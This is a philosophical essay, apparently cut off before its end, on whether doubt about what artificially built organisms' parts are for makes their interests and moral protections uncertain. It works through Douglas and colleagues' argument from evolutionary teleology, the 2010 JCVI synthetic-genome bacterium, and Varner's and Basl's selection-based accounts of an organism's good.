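# From uncertain function to uncertain moral protection: whether doubt about how an organism should work creates doubt about what it is owed

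## Function, interests and moral protections

The function of a part of a living thing is what that part is supposed to do, as opposed to whatever else it happens to do. Some philosophers hold that it is good for an organism to function well, and that what is good for an organism gives people moral reasons to protect it. If both claims are accepted and nobody can say what would count as functioning well for some organism, it may be unclear what is good for it, and so how people ought to treat it. Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013), in *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, set out this reasoning and rejected it. They were considering organisms that scientists might one day build from scratch, which would have no evolutionary past to settle what their parts are for.

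### What a heart is for

A human heart pumps blood, makes a thumping sound and takes up room in the chest. Almost everyone agrees that, of these, only pumping is its function, but they disagree about what makes it the function.

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes what philosophers usually want from a theory of function. The theory should show how talk of functions explains anything. It should distinguish functions from accidental benefits, such as the nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It should also allow for malfunction. A diseased heart that barely pumps still has the function of pumping, which is why a doctor calls it a bad heart. Not every philosopher accepts all of these demands, but the one about malfunction matters greatly for ethics, because without it an organism could not function badly and so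 could not be worse off for doing so.

An entity has a functional status if people can aptly describe it as functioning well or badly. A calculator has a functional status, but a pebble on a beach presumably does not. The term applies to whole entities as well as their parts. People readily say that a wolf with a failing heart is functioning badly, even though it sounds odd to ask what a wolf is for. Knowing an entity's functional status means knowing whether any standard of good functioning applies to it and, if so, which one. Functional uncertainty is doubt about either point.

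Several accounts could supply the standard. On the selected-effect account, a trait's function is the effect for which it was selected. This view developed from Larry Wright's 1973 proposal that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied the idea to natural selection, so that hearts are for pumping because pumping led selection to preserve hearts. Douglas and colleagues call this version Evolutionary Teleology and regard it as the prevailing approach in biology.

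On the usual view, an artefact's function is the purpose of whoever made or uses it. A calculator is for calculating because people build and use it with that aim. Use can be enough without design. If someone regularly sharpens knives on a stone, the stone is for sharpening knives.

On the organisational account, which Mossio et al. (2009) defend, a part's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining system that also maintains the part. For example, the heart moves oxygen around the body, and some of that oxygen keeps the heart's own cells alive.

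On the value-based account, calling something a function assumes that someone or something benefits from it. Ehring (1986), in *Accidental Functions*, noticed that many theories share one form: f is a function of a structure X in a system S if X does f and f contributes causally to G. The theories differ over G, which may be the survival of S, its capacity to reproduce, some goal of S, or some good of S. Defining G as some good of S makes value part of the concept of function. Mark Bedau's paper "Where's the good in teleology?", reprinted in the anthology *Nature's Purposes*, belongs to this line of thought.

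The causal-role account would block the argument from uncertain function to uncertain moral protection at its first step. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that "the heart's function is to pump" is part of an explanation of how animals manage to circulate blood. Earlier philosophers, he thought, had wrongly taken it to explain why animals have hearts. His model is an assembly line, which can produce a product such as a car because each worker can do some simpler task and the tasks come in a certain order. A worker's function is whichever of their abilities helps explain what the line can do.

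The definition generalises this to any system s that can ψ and any analysis A that explains how it can. Relative to A, a component x has the function of φ-ing if x can φ in s and A succeeds in explaining the system's ability to ψ partly by citing x's ability to φ. For the heart, s is the circulatory system, ψ-ing is transporting food, oxygen and wastes, and φ-ing is pumping.

Because the account defines function "relative to A", it names no single function for a part. If the assembly line makes several products, the same worker may have a different function for each. *Rethinking Biological Functions* counts both the heart's contraction and its generation of pressure waves as causal-role functions. Cummins allowed that it would not even sound odd to say that the heart functions as a noise-maker when explaining some psychological effect of heart sounds. We take pumping to be the heart's function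 because circulation is the capacity that people nearly always want to explain. A pathologist who analyzes a disease in the same way will find parts whose function is to help bring about death.

Cummins tried to rule out trivial analyses, such as explaining the total noise of the circulatory system by citing the noise of each part, including the heart. Everything in that explanation would be true, but he held that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts' capacities are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in kind from it, and that the organisation linking them is complex. Adding noises together meets all three criteria poorly. But the test is a matter of degree, as he admitted, and it removes only trivial analyses. When two serious ones remain, nothing in his account identifies the real function, and the choice depends on what the investigator wanted to explain.

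Cummins's causal-role account of function offers very little basis for judging what is good for an organism. A heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between its chambers, may be unable to move enough blood to sustain life. On the causal-role account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on teleology points out, such a heart lacks the function rather than malfunctioning. Cummins rejected the demand for an account of malfunction outright. A whole organism also has no function in his sense unless it is part of a larger system, such as a hive or an ecosystem. One could choose survival as the capacity to analyse and judge each part by how much it contributes, but the reason for choosing survival would have to come from outside the theory. Anyone who wants to derive an organism's good from its functions therefore needs one of the other accounts.

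The functionalist theory of mind, despite its name, is about what mental states are and takes no view on whether an organism is working as it should. It holds that a state is a pain or a belief because of its pattern of causes and effects. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that bodily damage typically causes and that typically leads to wincing and avoidance.

### Having an interest and taking one

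Sunlight is good for an oak and deep shade is bad for it, but as far as anyone knows, the oak does not care about either. Having an interest in something means only that it is good for you, while taking an interest in it means caring about it, which requires a mind. People can also have one kind of interest without the other. A baby has an interest in being vaccinated but takes no interest in it, and a smoker may take a keen interest in cigarettes even though they are bad for him.

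Joseph Moore, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, extends the point from trees to fungi and bacteria. A bright, hot, dry place is bad for a typical mushroom, methane is good for a bacterium that lives on it, and pure alcohol is bad for most bacteria. He says such organisms have interests in the sense that things can be good or bad for them, even though they take no conscious interest in anything.

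Not everyone would say that organisms such as oaks have interests. According to *Moral Status*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, having an interest means having a stake in how things go, and things can go better or worse for an individual only from its own point of view. Only a conscious being has a point of view. On this account, an oak needs sunlight to grow, but it makes no sense to say that sunlight makes the oak better off.

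The blog essay *Irrelevant Interests?* (2009) rejects a middle position, on which drought really does harm a plant but the harm does not matter because plants lack moral status. This position treats whether a thing has interests and whether it matters morally as separate questions. The essay calls this picture deeply confused and denies that plants have interests in the same way that we do.

Douglas and colleagues use "interest" in the wide sense. When they say that an organism has an interest in functioning well, they mean that functioning well is good for it, or "prudentially valuable", the philosophers' term for what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. The wide sense is useful because it leaves ethical questions open. A reader can agree that an oak has an interest in sunlight and still deny that anyone owes it sunlight. That reader must then reject the step from interests to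 moral reasons, where the disagreement is easy to see and argue about.

### Moral protections

An entity has a moral protection when its interests give others a moral reason to promote those interests, protect them, or refrain from setting them back. Someone who wrecks a working car for fun usually acts wrongly, but the wrong is to the owner. Trees can be like cars in this way. *What is sentience?* gives the example of a forest tree that stores carbon and produces oxygen, which benefits many beings who do matter morally. Those benefits may well create a reason, and sometimes a duty, not to kill the tree. But this is a duty regarding the tree, not a duty to it, so it does not show that the tree has any moral protections.

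David DeGrazia's definition of moral status, quoted in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), has the same structure: X has interests, moral agents have obligations regarding X, and those obligations rest at least partly on X's interests. A protection is weaker than an obligation, because it is a reason that other reasons can outweigh. An organism's moral protections therefore count against killing it, but they don't by themselves make killing it wrong.

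An entity is morally considerable if its interests should count in moral deliberation for its own sake. The term goes back to Kenneth Goodpaster's *On Being Morally Considerable* (1978), which distinguishes considerability from moral significance, the weight an entity's claims carry against those of others. Later writers have been less careful, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the term as extremely ambiguous: some use it for a moral status that comes in degrees, some for the full status of an adult human being, and some utilitarians for having one's pleasures and pains included in the sum. Here it has only the minimal sense defined above, so a being can be morally considerable even if its interests count for very little.

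We need to ask separately whether an entity has moral protections, what they cover and how strong they are. One could hold that an animal is protected against pain but not against a painless death, which limits what the protection covers. One could also hold that the reasons not to kill a dog are strong and the reasons not to kill a fish are very weak, which is a difference in strength. The strength of a protection is also a poor guide to moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral status notes that Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both think death is much worse for an ordinary adult human than for most animals. That alone would make the reason to save a human stronger than the reason to save a rabbit, even if the two had exactly the same status.

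Doubt about function bears most directly on what the protections cover. Even if everyone agreed that a laboratory-made organism was morally considerable, a technician who could not tell whether a reaction inside it was normal function or breakdown would not know whether to stop the reaction.

### The bacterium of 2010

In 2010, staff at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), a US genomics research organisation, reported the first bacterium with an entirely synthetic genome. As Douglas and colleagues describe it, the team assembled a variant of the *Mycoplasma mycoides* genome from simple chemical building blocks and inserted it into a bacterium of a different *Mycoplasma* species whose genetic contents they had removed. The resulting cell could reproduce and do the other things bacteria normally do.

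Only the genome was synthetic, and the cytoplasm, the working cell contents that surround it, came from the host. Newspapers still announced the first artificial life and accused the scientists of playing God. The U.S. Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues met and issued a report.

Whether the newspapers were right depends on what "artificial" means. Douglas and colleagues count an organism as artificial if people, or other rational beings, first constructed all its core elements to specification from chemically simple, non-living components, or if it descends from such an organism. It need not be novel, so an exact copy of a wild bacterium would qualify if somebody had built it this way. They say "first" because living things constantly replace their own parts, and an animal that starts life artificial should not stop being artificial by growing new tissue.

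Derived organisms come from existing life through a continuous causal process, such as reproduction or cell division. Human children are derived organisms. So are wheat, dairy cattle and genetically modified bacteria, although breeders and engineers make many of these to a specification. People have produced organisms to order since agriculture began, so design alone cannot explain the alarm in 2010. Douglas and colleagues trace the alarm to the use of non-living starting materials. They quote Joachim Boldt and Oliver Müller, who wrote in 2008 of a shift from "manipulatio", altering an existing organism, to "creatio", making a new form of life.

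The JCVI bacterium is hard to classify as natural or artificial. Its genome differed only slightly from the natural one, so it had an ancestor in an informational sense, but no chain of copying from cell to cell connected the two. Its cytoplasm did come from such a chain. The organism was artificial if the genome is a bacterium's only core element, but many biologists would deny that it is the only one, because structures in the cytoplasm and the membrane do much to govern how the cell develops and stays stable. Douglas and colleagues take no side, since they ask what would follow if someone did make an artificial organism.

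Under their definition, all descendants of an artificial organism are also artificial. A population that had evolved for a million years from a single built cell would therefore still consist of artificial organisms, though natural selection would have had ample time to give their parts functions. On the selected-effect account, function is hard to state when there is no history of selection, and this is true only of the founding cell and its early descendants.

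## The argument that uncertain function makes moral protections uncertain

### Organism or artefact

The first cell of an artificial lineage would have a designer and no ancestors, like a calculator, but it would feed, repair itself and divide like a wild bacterium. In the Uehiro Centre's *Towards the Creation of Artificial Life?*, an earlier comment on the JCVI bacterium, Douglas and Savulescu noted that the bacterium regulates its internal state, has a genome and can reproduce, as other living things do, but also has a modular construction that people designed, as machines do. They thought that anyone who values life as such urgently needs to know whether entities of this kind are living things, machines or something else. The question has little ethical importance for the many people, Douglas and Savulescu included, who think that what matters is whether a thing is conscious or sentient.

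In the 2008 article that Douglas and colleagues quote, Boldt and Müller saw a danger in metaphors common in synthetic biology, such as "Lego bricks" for segments of DNA and "living machines" for artificial organisms. These metaphors identify organisms with artefacts. Because people connect life with value, Boldt and Müller thought this might, in the very long run, weaken society's respect for higher forms of life. Their prediction is about human attitudes, so it could come true even if the organisms in the laboratory had no interests. *Some remarks on the argument appealing to nature against synthetic biology* calls the criticism unfounded. Douglas and colleagues reply that people respect higher animals for their mental capacities rather than for being alive, so it is unclear why blurring the line between organisms and artefacts would reduce that respect.

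Boldt (2018), in *Machine metaphors and ethics in synthetic biology*, raised a version of the worry that this reply does not fully answer. We explain a machine's behaviour by its parts, which reliably produce a result someone chose in advance, but we explain an animal's behaviour partly by what it wants and tries to avoid. Boldt argues that if people explained whole animals as they explain machines, they would have to treat wants and interests as illusions, and so would lose their grounds for thinking that animals matter morally. Mental capacities would then be no safer than life as a basis for respect.

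But Boldt is criticising a way of describing organisms, whatever their origin. He sees no reason to think that an engineered mammoth would differ in moral status from an elephant if the engineering left the relevant capacities intact. He even allows that a robot could be a moral agent if it could really reflect on its life and knew what emotions are like, and he thinks "machine" would then be the wrong word for it as a whole. None of this gives a reason to think that building an organism leaves its own moral status in doubt.

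Douglas and colleagues looked for such a reason. They took the vague worry that artificial organisms are neither clearly organisms nor clearly artefacts and restated it as one about functional status. The boundary between organisms and artefacts then matters because natural selection seems to determine what the parts of organisms are for, while the purposes of makers and users seem to determine what artefacts are for.

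### The premises

They call the result "the argument from evolutionary teleology". It runs as follows:

1. *Evolutionary Teleology*: a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. An evolved organism therefore functions well to the extent that it has the traits that selection favoured in its ancestors.
2. Artificial organisms did not evolve. Rational beings built them to a specification.
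3. So the functional status of artificial organisms is uncertain.
4. *Prudential Functionalism*: an organism has an interest in functioning well.
5. So it is uncertain what interests artificial organisms have.
6. *Moral Prudentialism*: an organism's interests give rise to moral protections.
7. So it is uncertain what moral protections artificial organisms have.
8. So people may treat artificial organisms wrongly, because they underestimate how strong or how broad those protections are.
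9. This risk weakens the moral case for creating artificial organisms, or strengthens the case against it.

Douglas and colleagues built the argument to test the most charitable version they could find of a common worry, and they rejected it. They object that it would give moral protections to bacteria. They also object that it would make what a person is owed depend on ancestry, so a "swamp person", exactly like an ordinary person but formed by chance, might lose protections. They add that genetically modified organisms raise the same doubt about function as artificial ones.

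It is hard to find anyone who defends the whole argument. Christiansen (2016) replied directly to the paper in *Synthetic Biology and the Moral Significance of Artificial Life*, but he objects that its definitions of artificial life and moral significance are too narrow. He thinks several objections to synthetic biology are best understood as claims that creating artificial life is acceptable only under certain conditions. Mirko Ancillotti, writing on The Ethics Blog, agrees with Douglas and colleagues that functional uncertainty does not make creating artificial life morally significant. He would still consider an organism's evolutionary history, because a synthetic organism has not developed alongside other species and might disrupt their ecosystems. That is a reason to be careful about releasing the organism, but it has nothing to do with what is good for it.

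The separate premises have more supporters. Douglas and colleagues describe Prudential Functionalism as an Aristotelian view and expect both it and Moral Prudentialism to attract significant philosophical support. But someone can accept the first without accepting the second. In *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, Coyne (2019) approaches synthetic organisms from a neo-Aristotelian position that combines a teleological philosophy of life with virtue ethics, the family of theories that put good character at the centre of morality. Someone who holds both views could think that a built organism has a good of its own and still judge the scientist mainly by the character the work expresses.

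The doubt in this argument must come from the claim that an artificial organism's functional status is uncertain. Prudential Functionalism and Moral Prudentialism only extend that doubt to its moral protections, much as a tax code turns doubt about someone's income into doubt about the tax they owe. If the organism's functional status were certain, both theses could be true and its moral protections could still be clear.

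Douglas and colleagues use more familiar cases to explain the danger of underestimating protections. People disagree about what protections human embryos, newborn babies, severely cognitively impaired adults and many animals have, and some would say that abortion and animal farming are wrongs that result partly from underestimating those protections. Farm animals are the most interesting comparison, because their functional status may also be unclear. People bred cows, pigs and chickens for food, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that farmers treat these animals harshly partly because people tie the animals' functions to human interests. This might also explain why many people morally judge the treatment of farm animals differently from the treatment of wild ones.

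They offer this only as a possibility and give no evidence for it. The profit motive in farming would explain much of the harshness without reference to function. Under their explanation, functional uncertainty could lead to wrongful treatment even by people who have never noticed the uncertainty. A farmer who thinks a pig is working as it should when it fattens quickly may be confidently applying the wrong standard.

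The final step does not imply that it is wrong to create an organism whose protections are unclear. As Douglas and colleagues point out, it is surely often permissible to create human embryos, although people disagree about what embryos are owed. The risk of wrongful treatment is one reason not to create a being, and that reason is stronger when such treatment is more likely. For example, breeding farm animals is easier to defend when the animals are likely to be treated well.

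### The artificial chimpanzee

An obvious way to remove the doubt would be to say that an artificial organism has whatever functions its maker gave it. Douglas and colleagues test this with an imaginary case in which a scientist builds an entity with all the characteristics of a typical chimpanzee embryo. It develops into something with the characteristics of a typical adult chimpanzee. The scientist made it only to use it in medical experiments.

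If the maker's purpose determined how this chimpanzee should function, as it does for a calculator, the chimpanzee would be functioning well as long as it was docile and a good model for human diseases. Douglas and colleagues highly doubt that anyone would describe it that way. Suppose the scientist builds another chimpanzee with a weakened immune system, so that human infections will take hold easily, and it catches pneumonia within a week. By the scientist's standard, its immune system is working as it should, and strengthening it would make the animal function worse. If Prudential Functionalism is also true, the chimpanzee has an interest in staying vulnerable to pneumonia. Most people would say instead that the animal is doing badly, whatever the scientist made it for.

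One could reply that the maker's purpose sets one standard among others. A vet could correctly call the animal both an excellent research subject and a very sick chimpanzee. But the standard by which the chimpanzee is sick did not come from the scientist, so anyone who gives this reply must accept that something else determines what functioning well is for a chimpanzee. Douglas and colleagues also leave open that makers' purposes might set the standard in some cases. For a built microbe that produces a drug and resembles no wild species, the maker's purpose may look like the only standard available.

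On Evolutionary Teleology, the standard for how a chimpanzee should work comes from its ancestors' history. A wild chimpanzee's immune system is for fighting infection because its ancestors' immune systems fought infection, which helped them leave descendants. The artificial chimpanzee has no such ancestors, so the standard for other chimpanzees doesn't apply to it, even if its immune system matches a wild chimpanzee's molecule for molecule.

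We could still judge an artificial organism by its closest evolved relative. This would give clear answers about the artificial chimpanzee, whose heart would be for pumping and whose immune system would be for fighting infection, as they are in wild chimpanzees. Douglas and colleagues object that the comparison becomes less relevant as artificial organisms become less like anything that evolved. Boldt mentions organisms that could be very different from evolved ones, some containing synthetic DNA parts from a variety of natural organisms and others having DNA with alternative base pairs, the chemical units in which genomes store information.

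Suppose a cell has a membrane modelled on one species and a metabolism modelled on another. Its closest relative depends on which part we look at, and the two relatives may provide conflicting standards for the whole cell, since a growth rate that is healthy in one species may be a sign of disease in the other. If an engineer invents a chemical pathway with no natural counterpart, that pathway cannot get its function from a relative.

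Douglas and colleagues also doubt that the comparison is justified even when the resemblance is close, because it is unclear why one animal's origins should determine how another ought to function. On safety, Boldt notes that biologists can assess the risks of a slightly modified organism from their experience with its natural template, whereas a radically new organism has no single template. Resemblance is good evidence about risk because organisms with similar structures tend to behave in similar ways. But Evolutionary Teleology makes function depend on history, and we already know that the artificial chimpanzee lacks a wild chimpanzee's history, however closely it resembles one.

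A defender of the comparison could say that the artificial chimpanzee is connected to that history. If the scientist copied its genome from a database, selection among past chimpanzees partly explains why it has the immune system it does. But the JCVI genome was linked to its natural model by this kind of copying, and Douglas and colleagues did not count that as continuous genetic transmission. Their statement of Evolutionary Teleology refers to traits that selection spreads and maintains in a population lineage, and it does not settle whether an organism can join a lineage through a computer file. Even if it can, a part that an engineer designed without a natural model would still have no selected effect.

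### Having no function and having an uncertain one

Taken strictly, Evolutionary Teleology gives a definite answer about an organism that someone has just built from an original design. Natural selection has never acted on the organism's parts, so they have no functions, and the organism functions neither well nor badly.

Philosophers who write about function know this result. *Functions and mental representation* treats Swampman, the original version of the swamp person, as one of the main objections to theories that base function on evolutionary history, and concludes that we should reject those theories. The objection depends on the theories clearly implying that Swampman's heart has no function, rather than leaving the question open.

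Some other accounts also imply that a newly finished organism has no functions yet. *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (2023) points out that both the organisational account and the generalised selected-effects theory, a broader relative of Evolutionary Teleology, require some history before anything has a function. That history may be much shorter, though. The generalised theory also counts selection among an individual's own parts, such as connections in its brain, so an artificial animal could acquire some functions during its lifetime.

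Douglas and colleagues summarise the argument by saying that we cannot determine an artificial organism's functional status by looking at what natural selection favoured, and that its functional status is therefore uncertain. This does not follow if selection is the only thing that could give an organism a functional status, because an organism with no history of selection would then definitely lack one. Similarly, we find out whether a woman is a grandmother by asking about her children's children, and if she has never had any children, we can be certain that she is not.

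Their longer discussion of the chimpanzee gives a more plausible source for the doubt. They say one possible lesson of the case is that we should not extend Evolutionary Teleology to artificial beings at all, which would leave us unsure about their functional status. On this reading, Evolutionary Teleology is true of evolved organisms, and something else may determine what it means for other beings to function well.

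Limiting the account in this way isn't strange, since anyone who thinks that calculators have functions already accepts that functions can come from somewhere other than natural selection. It is harder to say where an artificial organism's functions come from. It may have no functions if it belongs with other organisms, or the functions its maker intended if it belongs with artefacts. Some further account might cover both. The old doubt about whether such things are organisms or artefacts therefore makes it unclear which theory of function applies to them.

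Laboratory work could not remove this doubt. A palaeontologist may be unsure what the crest on an extinct animal's head was for because the evidence has disappeared, and a new fossil might help. But the builder of an artificial organism could have a record of every component and its effects and still not know whether the organism was functioning well. How much doubt remains depends on how confident a person is in a philosophical theory. Someone who is sure that only natural selection gives organisms functions has no doubt about the new chimpanzee, but someone who thinks this is only probable has to allow that its immune system might be able to malfunction.

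What the argument can establish depends on whether an organism has no function or an uncertain one. If the chimpanzee with pneumonia has no functions, nothing counts as functioning well for it, so Prudential Functionalism does not give it an interest in recovering. If all its interests depended on its functions, it would have no interests, and Moral Prudentialism would give it no protections. Since people could not then underestimate its protections, the argument would give no reason to worry about wronging the chimpanzee, and so no reason against creating it. It would also imply that the scientist had no reason, for the chimpanzee's own sake, to treat the pneumonia.

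That is hard to believe about an animal struggling to breathe. Prudential Functionalism does not require it, since the premise is only that an organism has an interest in functioning well, which leaves open whether it has other interests. The chimpanzee may also have an interest in not suffering. If so, lacking functions would remove only the interests that come from functioning well, and the reason to relieve its suffering would be as clear as for any other chimpanzee. The argument makes all of an artificial organism's interests uncertain only if they all depend on its functions.

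Now suppose the chimpanzee's functional status is uncertain. If the standard for wild chimpanzees applies, its immune system is malfunctioning and the animal has an interest in a stronger one, which gives people a reason to provide it. If the scientist's purpose sets the standard, the immune system is working properly and strengthening it would set back the animal's interests. A scientist who goes by their own purpose when the wild standard is correct will underestimate what the chimpanzee is owed. Douglas and colleagues describe this risk, which arises only when the organism might have a functional status that people have missed or got wrong.

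Playing safe is also harder here than in familiar cases of moral uncertainty. A person who is unsure whether a foetus has any moral protections can treat it as though it has them. But a technician who cannot tell whether a built cell is working properly or breaking down does not know which choice would give the cell the benefit of the doubt. For example, stopping the cell from dissolving after it delivers a drug protects its interests if dissolving is a breakdown, but sets them back if dissolving is how the cell should work.

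## The view that selection or design gives an organism its good

Several philosophers think an organism's past settles what is good for it, because selection gave the organism its ends. If so, the technician watching a built cell dissolve could tell from the cell's past whether to step in. These philosophers disagree about what counts as selection. The first cell of an artificial lineage has interests that come from selection if a designer's choices count, but not if only natural selection does.

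### Varner and the two plants

Suppose acid rain strips a sugar maple of its leaves in late summer. The maple doesn't mind, and if the only trouble were that people enjoy autumn colours, the harm would be to them. If the loss is bad for the maple, natural selection offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Maples have leaves because leaves captured light for earlier maples, which helped those trees survive and reproduce. A maple that loses its leaves too early has lost parts whose function is to capture light.

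The philosopher Gary Varner built a theory of interests on this idea in 1998. John Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, credits him as the first to use the selected-effect account to explain how organisms without feelings can have interests. Varner called these biological interests. He thought that conscious beings also have interests based on their desires, and that the two kinds can conflict.

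Varner based interests only on functions that come from natural selection, because he wanted to avoid ascribing interests to artefacts. Moosavi explains in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that, for Varner, artefacts get their functions from their designers' intentions, whereas organisms get theirs from a history of natural selection. Varner found the idea that can openers and cars have interests so absurd that he would have given up the biological part of his theory if it had implied this.

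The restriction also excludes artificial organisms. Two plants could match cell for cell, even though one grew from wild seed and the other was assembled in a laboratory. If both wilt in a drought, only the wild plant is worse off under the restriction. The laboratory plant has lost just as much water, but it has no biological interests for the drought to set back.

Basl was replying to Sune Holm, who had used an imaginary organism called Arto to show how odd this is. Arto's makers designed it only to maintain itself and reproduce. It has a membrane that filters matter. On Varner's theory, Arto has no interest in the membrane continuing to filter, and a membrane that stops filtering is not even damaged, strictly speaking, because it was never supposed to do anything.

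Arto has no desires either, so Varner's theory clearly implies that it has no interests and is owed no protection. Someone who accepts the theory could let the cell dissolve, or stop it from dissolving, without worrying for the cell's sake.

But Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why the difference between natural and artificial selection should matter to whether a thing has a good of its own. Kent Dunnington's review of Basl's 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, shows how strange it is to count only natural selection. If God had designed oaks for certain purposes, we would still have to say that oaks have no purposes. Natural selection may also be too broad a criterion. Moosavi mentions Bedau's argument that the crystals that form clay can meet the conditions for natural selection, but nobody thinks that clay has interests.

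### From ends to a good of one's own

In 2013 Basl and Ronald Sandler kept the idea that selection gives organisms their good, but dropped the requirement that the selection be natural. Their argument for organisms that cannot feel runs as follows:

1. The parts and processes of these organisms exist because selection favoured certain things that they did.
2. If an entity's parts and processes have a history of this kind, the entity is goal-directed.
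3. *The Sufficiency Thesis*: if an entity is goal-directed, it has a good of its own, and its goals determine what that good is.
4. So organisms that cannot feel have a good of their own.

Nectar illustrates the second step. Flowers make nectar today because earlier flowers that made it attracted pollinators and so left more descendants. Basl and Sandler conclude that a flower makes nectar in order to attract pollinators, rather than attracting them by accident. Having a goal in this sense requires no mind. Once the flower has goals, conditions can help or hinder it in reaching them, and under the Sufficiency Thesis that help is a benefit and that hindrance is a harm.

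Basl and Sandler accept that biologists and engineers use several notions of function for different purposes, and their argument does not require selection to be the only source of functions. They make the narrower claim that only selection can explain how a part comes to be *for* something, as opposed to merely contributing to some result.

Basl's 2019 book made the account more exact. As Moosavi reports it, something is good for a non-sentient organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one. The organism has E as an end if and only if its ancestors belonged to a population in which selection for E acted on individual organisms. Basl added the condition about individuals to avoid asking whether a whole organism shares the ends of its parts.

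Basl left the word "function" out of this definition so that his account would not depend on whether the selected-effect account is the right theory of function. This weakens the link between uncertainty about function and uncertainty about interests. A person could be unsure whether a cell is functioning well, because she is unsure what "function" means, and still be sure what Basl's definition implies about the cell's good.

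Basl infers interests from ends partly because reaching an end intuitively seems good for the thing that has it. He adds that these interests are not arbitrary, do not reduce to anyone else's, and belong to the organism because the ends do. Critics such as the environmental philosopher Katie McShane deny that facts about what caused a thing to exist can show that anything is good for it.

### Design as selection

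Read literally, the 2019 definition gives Arto no ends, because Arto has no ancestral population. But in his reply to Holm, Basl argues that Arto's membrane is for filtering because Arto's designers put it there to filter. He counts choosing a part for what it does as a kind of selection, even if it involves none of the ingredients of natural selection, such as inherited variation or differences in fitness. Basl uses the term "teleo interests" for interests that an entity has only because it is organised towards ends. He thinks organisms and artefacts both have them and differ only in the kind of selection that produced the ends.

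Basl admits that nobody has worked out exactly which choices give a thing a function. Acting on an intention to produce a result cannot be enough. In a case that Christopher Boorse invented in 1976, a man irritated by a barking dog kicks it to cause it pain and breaks its leg. The fracture exists because the man wanted to hurt the dog, yet it sounds wrong to say that this is the fracture's function. Basl and Sandler reply that a thing can function as something without that being its function, as a laptop does when it holds a door open for a minute.

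They allow that some fractures could have such a function. If experimenters broke the legs of a whole group of dogs to see how pain affects the brain, causing pain would plausibly be the purpose of each fracture. The difference between a passing use and a real purpose therefore seems to depend on how settled and systematic the plan is. If a laboratory builds an artificial organism to make insulin and a hospital later uses it as a fluorescent marker, whether the organism has acquired a new end could depend on how established the new use has become.

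Basl accepts that an organism that came together by pure chance, like the swamp person, would have no teleo-interests. He imagines throwing parts over his shoulder as he searches through a box of gears, and the parts happening to land in the arrangement of a clock. He denies that the result is a clock, since telling the time is not its end, and failing to wind it would frustrate nothing. A dog that formed by chance could still suffer, though, and he thinks torturing it would be bad.

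Basl and Sandler also accept that two organisms could be exactly alike and have different goods. They admit that this is counterintuitive, since two identical plants doing the same things in the same place would seem to be doing equally well. But they find it more plausible that acid rain is bad for maples than that a thing's good can never depend on its history, and they know of no other acceptable account of why it is bad for them. This defence is only as strong as the claim that there is no alternative, and Holm proposed one that bases an organism's interests on its capacity to maintain itself.

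On this view, the technician's answer depends on the cell's design. Dissolving achieves one of the cell's ends if the engineers chose a weak membrane so that it would dissolve, but harms the cell if they meant it to survive. A newly built organism therefore has definite interests, and the engineers may be able to look up what remains unclear.

People can build an organism without understanding all of it, so its design does not always show what each part is for. The Venter Institute made JCVI-syn3.0, for example, by cutting a bacterium down to a nearly minimal set of genes. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that 149 of those genes, about 31%, had no fully specific known function when the cell's makers described it. For 79 of the 149, biologists could not even name a broad category of function. The designers kept most of the genes because the cell grew badly or not at all without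 them. They selected for growth, so growth is plausibly one of the cell's ends, but they had no more particular purpose in mind for many of the parts. Someone who saw one of these parts behaving unusually could not tell from the design whether anything was wrong.

### Thermostats and corkscrews

The argument for organisms also applies to a thermostat. Engineers chose its parts because they help keep a room at a set temperature, so the thermostat is goal-directed, and by the Sufficiency Thesis it has a good of its own. The same is true of cars, wheelbarrows and, in Dunnington's example, corkscrews. The only exceptions are artefacts that someone made by accident. Critics reject the whole approach because, if functions or ends are enough for interests, far too many things have interests. Moosavi calls this objection the problem of scope.

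Basl and Sandler looked for a difference between organisms and artefacts that would justify saying that only organisms have a good of their own. They think that citing life itself, without explaining why it matters, just repeats the claim that organisms are special. They didn't think that responding to disturbances and self-repair supplied the difference either, because computers speed up their fans when they get hot and quarantine infected files. Living things might also have evolved without any capacity for self-repair if it had brought no advantage. That would leave only metabolism, which may just be part of what "alive" means.

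The comparison with computers is rather hasty. A computer that speeds up its fan does not make the fan, while a cell continually makes the parts that keep it going. This difference matters much more in Holm's alternative than in Basl and Sandler's account.

Basl and Sandler also argue that an organism does not need a natural origin to have a good. They describe an idealised organism with only the genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. Cutting off its nutrients makes it less able to do these things, and they see no reason to deny that this is bad for the organism merely because engineers chose its genes.

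Having found no relevant difference, they accept that artefacts have a good of their own. They point out that people already say that going without an oil change is bad for a car, and that even after human extinction it would still seem bad for cast-iron pans to sit in water and for cars to rust. Moosavi has a simpler explanation. When we say that washing a knife by hand is good for it, we typically mean that it is good for the knife's functioning, not for the knife itself. The same could be true of the pans, since rust makes a pan a worse pan whether or not it is bad *for* the pan.

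Basl and Sandler think the conclusion is easier to accept once people see how little it implies about how to treat artefacts. Basl goes on to deny that teleo-interests matter morally, and anyone who agrees with him gives up Moral Prudentialism for these interests. Biocentrists, who hold that all living things are morally considerable, cannot accept the conclusion as easily, because if an oak's teleo-interests give people a reason to protect it, a corkscrew's would seem to do the same.

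### Whether artefacts borrow their ends

Paul Taylor, a leading biocentrist, replied to the problem of scope in 1986 by arguing that a machine's goals are derivative, whereas a living thing's goals are original. On this view, a thermostat aims at a steady temperature only because people want the temperature to be steady. Basl and Sandler argue that "derivative" can mean two things, and that neither meaning supports Taylor's conclusion.

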